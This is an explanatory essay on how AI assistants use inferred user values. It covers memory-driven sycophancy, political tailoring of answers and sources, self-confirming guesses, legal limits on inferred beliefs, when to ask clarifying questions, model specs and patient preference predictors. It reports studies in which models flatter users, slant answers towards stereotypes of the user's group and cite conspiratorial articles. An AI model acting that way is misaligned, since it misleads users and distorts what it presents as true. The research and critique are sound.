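Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to tell users what it thinks they want to hear. Users are often right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counted agreement as sycophantic only when the assistant went along with a claim it should have corrected, qualified or resisted.

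In one experiment, 14 models received 3,298 messages written for invented users. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the right user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. A profile of a different user made little difference, so the effect came from the match between the person and the message. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. It was smaller when a long conversation about science and maths came between the profile and the message.

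Jain and colleagues built memory profiles from the conversations of 38 students who used a chatbot for two weeks. Five models then gave advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Adding a profile raised the estimated chance that a model found no fault with the user by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5.1 showed no significant change, so memory profiles don't always cause flattery.

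Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only limited support, in three large sets of ratings, for the popular explanation that people reward flattery when they rate answers for training. People preferred the more agreeable answer slightly more often than the less agreeable one, and often where agreement was appropriate. AI judges may add to the problem. When the researchers had a model write grading rules for "social harmony", the rules rewarded avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on 20 sets of rules like this showed only about 3 points more inappropriate agreement than when it was trained on their opposites.

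### Answers tailored to politics

Politics is a harder case, because many political questions have no agreed answer against which to check an assistant. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems. Scripted users revealed a political view in small talk, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, four of the systems behaved quite differently:

| System | Response to questions about abortion |
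|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Answered users and moved towards each one's view |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Took a position for 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, without moving towards their view |
| Grok 4.3 | Moved towards conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers |
| Gemma 4 | Declined to take a position for anyone |

All six systems went along with users' opinions about pineapple on pizza, so those that didn't tailor their answers on abortion were able to. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six gave every user much the same answer. Grok also applied its guess to gun control, which the users hadn't mentioned. Timoneda notes that neither OpenAI's December 2025 rules for its models nor Anthropic's 2025 post on political even-handedness covers how to treat a user whose politics the assistant has inferred.

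A profile can also change which sources an assistant uses. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) asked six current models from OpenAI and Anthropic five questions about the 2026 midterm elections. For each question, every model had the same ten search results, with or without a one-sentence memory about the user. A memory that the user was a Republican shifted the first three sources to the right, by about as much as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. A memory that the user was a Democrat shifted them left by less, perhaps because the models' sources already leaned left, and this shift could have been chance.

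The models didn't clearly act on subtler clues. College professors in the United States are mostly Democrats and real estate brokers tend to be Republicans, but having either job in memory had no significant effect on the sources. On this evidence, an assistant that has saved "Mara is a Democrat" is a bigger concern than one that has saved only her job. But an assistant that guesses her party from her posts and saves the guess as a fact raises the same concern as the first.

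One memory, which described a user who distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about problems with the election, had a more serious effect. Given this memory, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing a false or conspiratorial claim in 54% of answers, compared with 24% without it. The OpenAI models never cited these articles. An answer can cite an article to rebut its claim, which might help a user with such a theory, but Hagar didn't measure how often the answers did that.

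Other studies find similar shifts. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) collected 30,990 responses from six models and found that they shifted substantially when the person asking was described as a conservative Republican. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that ten models changed their positions in response to a user's ideology and even to politically loaded wording.

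### When tailoring is useful

There is a good case for an assistant using what it knows about a user, since giving everyone the same answer would waste a lot of people's time. If Mara asks for a summary of the housing plan, an assistant that knows she cares about wildlife can start with what will happen to the meadow. If she likes a particular newspaper, she may be glad to see it cited. Explaining a policy in terms of what a person cares about respects their outlook and may help them understand the policy.

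Tailoring becomes flattery when it changes what the assistant presents as true or hides a good reason to disagree. The summary can begin with the meadow, but it should still mention that half the land will become a park and that the new homes might lower rents. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of long-term memory, similarly counts a memory as harmful when an answer that should be neutral and factual is slanted towards the user's beliefs or attributes.

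In Jain and colleagues' political test, students compared explanations of policies written with and without their chat history. The history alone made no significant difference to how closely the explanations matched their views, but the match was closer when the model had guessed those views correctly. The analysis doesn't rule out that these students would have found any explanation closer to their views. A closer match could also mean either that the model chose relevant examples or that it left out the other side, and it can be hard to tell which.

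A system that acts on a profile can also respond to a stereotype instead of the person. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave 13 models a description of the user's political group, an opinion from the user, or both. The description alone moved all 13 towards the view they associated with the group. In some cases the description outweighed the user's stated opinion. When a user described as a "Committed Conservative" expressed a left-leaning opinion, two models moved right by almost 7 points on a scale from −10 to 10.

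The user hadn't asked for that, so it isn't even flattery. Suppose Mara's party backs the development and she explains why she opposes it. Given her party affiliation, an assistant might answer with the party's arguments, as if that were considerate. She would also find this hard to spot. In the study, AI judges detected one-sided reasoning less often in answers shaped by a group description than in those shaped by a stated opinion.

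### How a guess confirms itself

Lock-in occurs when a guess shapes the evidence meant to test it. An assistant guesses what Mara values and tailors its suggestions to that guess. She responds to those suggestions, and the assistant treats her response as evidence that it guessed correctly.

Suppose an assistant is 60% sure that a user puts nature first. Given an even mix of wildlife charities and homeless shelters, she would pick a wildlife charity with probability 0.8 if the guess were right and 0.4 if it were wrong. Each wildlife pick would double the odds in favour of the guess, so after three in a row the assistant would be 92% sure.

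But the assistant has already acted on its guess, so each list has three wildlife charities and one shelter. If each charity's appeal stays the same, Mara would pick a wildlife charity 67% of the time even if she didn't put nature first. Three such picks should therefore make the assistant only about 80% sure that she does. If it doesn't account for the fact that it chose the list, it will count its own guess as evidence.

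Omissions make this worse, because Mara can't object to the assistant leaving out a shelter if she doesn't know it considered one. She may also adapt by asking more about wildlife after several conversations about it, and the assistant would save that too. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) argues that personalising models only replaces an echo chamber that everybody shares with a smaller one for each person.

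The loop is easier to break in a conversation than in a feed, because Mara can tell the assistant that its guess about her is wrong. Experiments provide good evidence that profiles change answers and that conversations with AI can change people's views. But none of them followed real users through the whole loop, so we don't know how often a wrong guess survives months of ordinary use.

### Judging visa applicants by their posts

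A user can argue with an assistant, but visa applicants usually can't argue with the officer who reads their posts. In June 2025 the US State Department began reviewing the online presence of everyone applying for a student or exchange visa, and told them to make their profiles public. It extended the review to skilled workers on H-1B visas and their families that December, and to journalists and others in October 2026.

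The officially stated aim is to find people who are inadmissible or a threat to national security. According to press reports, the instructions to officers in the June 2025 cable covered hostility towards American culture as well as support for terrorism and antisemitic harassment. A post may explicitly support a terrorist group, but officers usually have to infer hostility to a culture.

Even a fairly accurate officer would wrongly flag many applicants, because few are likely to be hostile. If 1% are hostile, and the officer flags 80% of them and 5% of everyone else, only about one in seven flagged applicants is hostile.

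Legal challenges have mostly concerned people already in the United States. In September 2025 a federal judge in Boston ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting foreign students and academics for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech. The next month, three labour unions sued over the government's monitoring of visa holders' and permanent residents' posts, arguing that it frightened their members into silence. Applicants abroad are in a much weaker legal position because American courts rarely review a consular officer's decision to refuse a visa.

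### The law on inferred beliefs

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to tell people when profiling them and gives people the right to object, as Alizadeh and colleagues note. It also generally forbids processing data that reveal political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, with exceptions such as explicit consent.

The EU's Court of Justice has read this ban broadly. In 2022 it considered a Lithuanian rule that required officials to publish details of their interests, including a partner's name. A partner's name can reveal someone's sexual orientation, and the court decided that data which indirectly reveal a protected trait are protected too. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct. A company that wrongly concludes from Mara's posts that she is religious therefore can't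 use the error as a defense. A score for tradition isn't on the protected list but could fall under the ban if it reveals her religion.

There is also an exception for data that people have clearly made public themselves. It would probably cover a post in which Mara names her party, but it is less clear that it covers a belief she never stated, which a program inferred from her remarks about meadows.

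The legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that European law gave people too little control over what organisations infer about them. They proposed a "right to reasonable inferences" for inferences that could invade someone's privacy or damage their reputation, or that are hard to verify and affect an important decision. Before using such an inference, an organisation would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and methods are reliable. The person could then challenge the inference.

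An employer who wanted to reject Mara because her posts suggested a low regard for rules would struggle to justify it. Complaints about a council are a poor basis for judging an employee and of doubtful relevance to most jobs. The employer would also need evidence that the method works for individuals, which the few studies comparing value profiles with people's own answers don't provide.

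## When an assistant should act on inferred values and when it should ask

An assistant that isn't sure what Mara wants can usually ask her. But answering takes her time, and if the assistant asked about every choice, she might as well do the work herself. Whether a question is worth asking depends on how much effort it takes her to answer and how much it is likely to save her.

### When a question is worth its cost

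Suppose the assistant's guess about what Mara wants is right with probability *p*, and she loses *L* if it acts on a wrong guess. Acting straight away then has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*. A question costs her *c* in time and annoyance. If her answer would settle the matter completely, the assistant should ask when:

(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*

The left side is the value of information, the amount that knowing the answer is expected to save.

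The assistant is 70% sure that Mara would give her $500 to the land trust. If it is wrong, she would feel that $100 had been wasted. She also wants a letter to the council, and the assistant is 70% sure that she wants it to be formal. The wrong tone would bother her about as much as losing $5, and so would answering a question.

| Decision | *p* | *L* | Expected loss from acting | Cost of asking | Better choice |
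|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where to send the donation | 0.7 | $100 | $30 | $5 | Ask |
| Tone of the letter | 0.7 | $5 | $1.50 | $5 | Act |

The assistant is equally sure about the donation and the letter, so its confidence alone can't determine when it should ask. It should make the donation without asking only if it is more than 95% sure. It should never ask about the letter, because a mistake there would be no worse for the user than being asked, even if the assistant were sure to make one.

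An answer is worth more if it covers several decisions. If Mara's answer would settle the tone of four letters, acting on the guess would have an expected loss of $6, so a question that costs $5 would be worth asking. But the assistant would have to save her answer, and a saved preference can later affect decisions she never meant it to cover.

People also don't always give the answer they would usually give. Suppose there are only two charities, and Mara's answer matches what she wants with probability *q*. If the assistant follows her answer, the expected loss is (1 − *q*)*L* instead of zero, so the question saves only:

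(1 − *p*)*L* − (1 − *q*)*L* = (*q* − *p*)*L*

In the surveys that asked people the same question twice, roughly one answer in eight seemed to differ from the person's usual one, which would make *q* about 0.87. At that rate, asking about the donation would save $17, still well above the cost of asking.

The formula gives an odd result if the assistant is 90% sure of its guess. An answer that contradicted the guess would more likely be a slip than a correction, so under the formula the assistant should send the money to the land trust even if Mara has just named the homeless shelter. The formula treats her answer only as evidence of what she wants, but it is also a decision about her own money. The assistant could remind her of the meadow, but ignoring her answer would be overstepping.

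Mistakes matter less when she can undo them. If she would notice a wrong donation half the time and spend $10 worth of effort getting the money back, a wrong guess would cost an average of $55 instead of $100. The expected loss from acting would be $16.50, so the assistant should still ask. But if it filled in the donation form and waited for her to confirm, she would almost certainly notice a mistake. The expected loss would then fall to about $3, if she reads the form and reading it takes almost no time.

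Overconfidence is a bigger problem. Suppose the assistant is 97% sure about the donation, but only 70% of the guesses it makes with that much confidence are right. It calculates an expected loss of $3 and acts, but the true expected loss is $30. Too little confidence would cost much less, because an unnecessary question costs only $5. When the stakes are high and nobody has checked how often an assistant's confident guesses are right, it should lean towards asking. Most guesses about values probably meet these conditions, given that Alizadeh and colleagues' models described the owners of suspended accounts.

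### Agents that estimate what a question is worth

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an agent called REVOIR that makes this comparison before each reply. It uses a language model for every step:

1. It writes several guesses about what the user means and weights each by how well it fits the conversation.
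2. It drafts some questions and imagines how the user would answer each one if a given guess were true.
3. It estimates how much better its response would be with those answers, and subtracts the cost of reading and answering the question.
4. It asks only if the result is better than acting now.

If the user can correct a wrong response, REVOIR also counts what it would learn from the correction, so it may act before asking even when it is unsure.

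A common alternative is to ask the question that would reduce uncertainty the most. Suppose the assistant has no idea whether Mara prefers birds or bats. Asking would remove that uncertainty, but if the land trust protects both, her answer wouldn't change where the money goes, so REVOIR would give the question no value.

The first test used ambiguous factual questions. One language model played the user and another judged the answers. Agents that simply reasoned about whether to ask a question rarely asked one, and their answers were less accurate than REVOIR's. Giving GPT-5.4 mini more time to reason didn't help much. Above a low reasoning setting, it asked very few questions, apparently because it used the extra reasoning to compose an answer.

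Methods that aimed to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as REVOIR when the agent's answer was final, but with GPT-5.4 mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. When users could correct the agent, REVOIR was the most accurate. With a small Llama model, it was also the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total once corrections were possible.

The second test is closer to inferring values. In a text simulation, agents prepared meals for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk or having drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of these preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Even without the examples, REVOIR nearly matched an agent that always asked, while asking about one-eleventh as many questions.

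These results suggest that choosing questions well matters more than asking many. But the best version still missed more than 40% of the users' preferences, and simulated users don't get bored or close the app. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also had to choose the penalty for asking a question, and in the cooking test they set it close to zero. REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can undervalue a question that is useful only with a second one.

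### What questions do to the people who answer them

The calculation so far assumes that asking a question affects only what the assistant knows. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested in *Is That Clear?* whether asking one also affects how carefully people check the result.

Each of 180 people received three of six everyday tasks, such as choosing a car, planning a trip to New York or buying a smart lock. Every task had three parts, each with a stated requirement and a preference that the person had not yet expressed. For the lock, one requirement was installation within a week, and the unexpressed preference was whether the person would install it or have someone else do it.

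Half the participants received an answer straight away. For the other half, the assistant asked about preferences in two of the three parts, then followed them. Everyone saw one correct answer and two that each broke one requirement. In one of these two, the assistant respected a person's wish to install the lock but chose a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

| | No questions | Two questions |
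|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a wrong answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered to them (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |

Participants who answered the questions were more satisfied and were less likely to request changes because of personal preferences (11% of answers, compared with 19%). They also became more willing to accept the assistant's answers, whether correct or wrong. The gap between their acceptance of correct and wrong answers was about the same as in the other group, so they weren't clearly worse at telling the two apart.

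People who were asked questions accepted more errors, mainly in the parts the assistant had asked about. They left the faulty paragraph unchanged 72% of the time when it concerned one of those parts and 59% of the time when it concerned the part with no question, compared with 57% for people who were asked no questions at all. So a question about one part didn't noticeably make people accept errors in another, although they spent less time on the answer as a whole.

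Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. Answering a question may make people feel that the matter is settled, or they may like a paragraph because it follows their choice. The study can't separate the two, because a paragraph matched a person's stated preference only if the assistant had asked. The tasks were also imaginary, and people might check more carefully before spending their own money.

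If the same thing happens with Mara's donation, a question could create a new risk. Suppose she has said she wants to make a single payment. The assistant asks whether she prefers wildlife or housing, she chooses wildlife, and it finds a wildlife charity that accepts only monthly payments. She may be less likely to notice the mismatch because the choice of charity feels like her own. An assistant that has just asked a question should check that part of its answer again, as Zheng and colleagues recommend.

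### The case against asking

Questions also interrupt people. If each question costs Mara $5, twenty a day would cost her $100, and the twentieth would probably annoy her more than the first. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *PrefIx* that an agent can complete a task correctly and still frustrate its user by constantly asking for confirmation. They gave simulated users different preferences about how to interact, including how often to confirm a step. Agents that took these preferences into account scored 7.6% higher on average for user experience. AI models assigned the scores, and their ratings matched people's only moderately to fairly well.

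People therefore differ in how much a question burdens them, and an assistant has to infer that too. It could ask Mara once how often she wants it to check with her, since her answer would apply to hundreds of later decisions.

Questions can also steer people. If the assistant asks "Wildlife or homelessness?", Mara may not think of the local newspaper. She might rank the charities differently if asked to name an amount for each. She may also have had no preference until the question prompted one, in which case her answer partly depends on the wording. In Zheng and colleagues' study, each option came with a benefit and a drawback, which is better than a bare choice, but someone still had to decide which drawbacks to mention.

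Her answers can have the same faults as her posts. Her neighbours won't see her answer to a private question, but she may still say what sounds generous, especially if she thinks the company keeps a record. She may also still be misinformed, or furious when she answers.

These objections are weak reasons to rely on the posts instead. The posts have most of the same faults, and they are about a housing development rather than a donation. The assistant can at least ask about the decision it has to make. The objections are much stronger for small choices, where a good answer could save a few dollars at most.

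### Between asking and acting

Besides asking or acting silently, an assistant can act and state its assumption. For example, it can add a note to the letter, "I've kept this formal. Tell me if you'd like it friendlier." If it guessed correctly, Mara can ignore the note. This works well for a draft, but after the money has gone, stating the assumption only helps if she can get the money back.

It can also offer options that reflect different values:

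- $500 to the land trust, if protecting nature matters most to her
- $250 each to the land trust and the homeless shelter, if she wants to support both
- $500 to the local newspaper, if her main concern is how the council behaves

A list like this makes Mara compare the causes, which she never had to do in her posts. It also shows her alternatives that the assistant might otherwise have dropped without telling her, although the assistant still chooses what goes on the list.

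Splitting the money without asking can be worse than acting on the guess. If her loss is proportional to the amount that goes to the wrong charity, an even split between two charities costs her $50 whichever one she prefers. Giving it all to the one she is 70% likely to prefer has an expected loss of $30. The split is better only if she wants to support both or if a large mistake is disproportionately bad.

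Whether an assistant should act or ask may depend on why it is unsure. An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, discuss this for home assistants, which might adjust the lights automatically if they have often seen a person do so in the same situation, but only suggest it in a new one. A 70% guess that Mara would support a wildlife charity could come from what people with her politics usually support, in which case a question could teach the assistant a lot about her. It could also come from her own record of giving to wildlife charities seven times out of ten. She may then simply like variety, and more questions wouldn't make her predictable. But she may still know what she wants today, so it is worth asking her before making a $500 donation, even if it isn't before adjusting a lamp.

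An and colleagues also suggest that users could limit how often the assistant asks, and that the assistant should sometimes stop looking for a stable preference because there isn't one. Their paper is a proposal without an experiment, so it isn't clear how well assistants could tell these cases apart.

They also want assistants to show the evidence for a guess instead of a bare percentage. Mara's assistant could tell her, "I suggested the land trust because you often post about the meadow. I don't know what you've given to before." She could reply "not true for me" or tell it not to use her posts. A visible profile should also record where each entry came from, because something she said deserves more trust than a guess.

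Letting people edit their profiles won't necessarily make them accurate. Röttger and colleagues found that people seldom edit AI drafts of their own opinions, and Mara could easily approve a profile that sounds right but isn't. An and colleagues acknowledge that explanations can make people rely more on bad suggestions. Showing her the relevant line when it is about to affect a decision would probably help, since few people will review 19 value scores in a settings menu. She could correct "I'm about to send this to a wildlife charity because I think you put nature first" much more easily than a score of 3.9 for protection of nature.

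### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents on how their models should behave. Both deal with the same trade-off, but neither gives a formula for when to ask.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection covers how a model should use past conversations and memories to judge what people prefer.

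In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's guidance that following instructions only literally fails people in situations they didn't anticipate, while a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" takes their choices away. OpenAI therefore wants the model to consider how relevant information or more time to think might affect a user's decision. For example, the model can mention that someone might regret sending an angry email. But it must not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

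This would settle the odd result of the formula in favour of Mara's own answer.

According to Mowshowitz, under the new Spec, models should also cover the likely meanings of an ambiguous request if possible, check when a user might not endorse the request on reflection, and seek clarification or offer a safer alternative where needed. Earlier versions contained similar advice. OpenAI (2025) told models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and gave the example of an assistant that deletes every file when someone asks it to clean up their desktop. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* outlines an older version that included stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions among its guidelines, which are defaults that context can override.

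Anthropic's constitution (Askell et al.) gives Claude much the same advice. Claude should look for the most plausible reading of a request, neither too literal nor too liberal. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several, while someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its argument changed. Claude should also respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. The constitution treats a user's reliance on Claude as acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection.

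Askell and colleagues recognise that waiting for a reply can greatly delay long autonomous tasks. They suggest that Claude ask its question and keep working in the meantime, or make its choices clear and reversible. The best time to stop for confirmation is usually just before a destructive action. This is close to the rule for Mara's donation, where a mistake is expensive and hard to undo.

OpenAI and Anthropic differ more in style than in what they would have an assistant do for Mara. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's approach as based on rules and Anthropic's as based on character, and thinks the October revision widened the contrast. According to his summary, OpenAI wants models to use what they know about a user, preferably silently or naturally, without overgeneralising or overriding the details of a request. Silence makes conversation smoother and suits small choices such as using British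 spelling. But it could work against Mara when the assistant suggests a donation, because she couldn't see that her posts had influenced the suggestion.

Models don't always follow their companies' guidelines. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that, at a minimum, a company's model should satisfy the company's guidelines when another copy of the model is the judge. Anthropic's models did so about 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%.

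Those models and guidelines are now old, and some of the failures were doubtful. For example, the judges penalised models for giving CPR instructions, because OpenAI's wording at the time called for generic advice and a disclaimer. OpenAI has since published its own tests, which Guo and Wolfe (2026) introduced in March, before the latest revision. An overall score also doesn't show how well a model decides when to ask.

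### When nobody can ask

Suppose Mara is unconscious after an accident, and her doctors need to know whether she would want to stay on a ventilator. If she left no instructions, they will usually ask a relative or another surrogate, who is supposed to choose what she would have chosen.

Surrogates often wrongly predict what treatment a patient would want. In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had discussed treatment wishes with them. An experiment by Peter Ditto and colleagues, published in 2001, also found that discussing a written directive didn't make surrogates more accurate, though some pairs felt afterward that the surrogate understood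 the patient better. Surrogates also tend to assume that patients want what they would want themselves, much as Epstein and colleagues' raters tended to see their own values in other people's posts.

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, which would use survey data to estimate what people similar to the patient want. Ten years later, Brian Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised version. They would train a language model on material such as a patient's emails, social media posts and past medical decisions, then have it predict which treatment the patient would choose. They suggest it could help surrogates and doctors, and argue that it is technically feasible and ethically desirable.

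The 2024 paper proposed such a system but didn't test it. Nolan and colleagues tried language models on a related task the same year, but the patients were invented, so there were no real wishes to check the recommendations against. The nearest evidence comes from much simpler predictors. In 2007 Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates with a rule that assumed everyone would want treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate again. Both predicted patients' wishes correctly about 78% of the time.

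So a personalised predictor would have to beat a rule that uses no information about the patient, not just the 68% average for surrogates. Personal data may not be enough to do that. In the earlier digital twin results, hundreds of a person's survey answers sometimes added almost nothing to a prediction based on what is typical. Mara's public posts are also mostly about a meadow. Private emails about her father's last illness, if she wrote any, might be far more useful.

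No predictor could be perfect, because patients change their minds. In a 2014 review by Auriemma and colleagues, more than 70% of preferences about end-of-life care stayed the same over time in 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures. The patients in most accuracy studies were also imagining their condition. People often adapt to disabilities they once thought unbearable, so a correct prediction of what a healthy Mara would say may not match what she would want after living with the injury.

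If a patient can't choose her own treatment and nobody knows her wishes, it seems better to follow a program's prediction than a relative's less accurate guess. Neither is her own choice, so the objection that following a prediction doesn't respect her autonomy applies to both. The objection is stronger if she would want her daughter to decide, even knowing that her daughter might be less accurate. A program that predicts only which treatment she would choose would miss that preference.

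The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin raised another objection to the original predictor, that even reliable statistics about similar people may be the wrong kind of reason for a decision about one person. Earp and colleagues' version is less open to this objection because it uses the patient's own words. But language models tend to fill gaps with what is typical, and it may be impossible to tell how much of a prediction about Mara came from her own words and how much from patterns among women her age.

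Her emails contain other people's secrets, and she may never have agreed to let a hospital read them. A hospital short of beds could have an incentive to accept a prediction that she would refuse treatment. Her daughter might find it hard to dispute a prediction presented as more reliable than her own knowledge of her mother. Showing her daughter the relevant emails would be safer than giving her only a verdict, because she could judge for herself whether her mother was joking or frightened.

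The rule for asking no longer helps, but a similar calculation can show how sure the doctors should be. Suppose that wrongly withdrawing treatment would be five times as bad for Mara as wrongly continuing it for a while. If she would refuse treatment with probability *r*, withdrawing it has the lower expected loss only when 5(1 − *r*) is less than *r*, so *r* must be above about 83%. A prediction that is right 68% of the time wouldn't be enough by itself. The doctors could continue treatment for an agreed period and then reconsider. The five-to-one ratio is itself a value judgment, though, and someone who dreads being kept alive by machines might reverse it.

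While she is well, Mara could have the program predict her answers, correct the wrong ones and record whether she would want her daughter to overrule it. She would still be imagining an illness she has never had, but the doctors would have her own decisions as well as a guess based on her posts.
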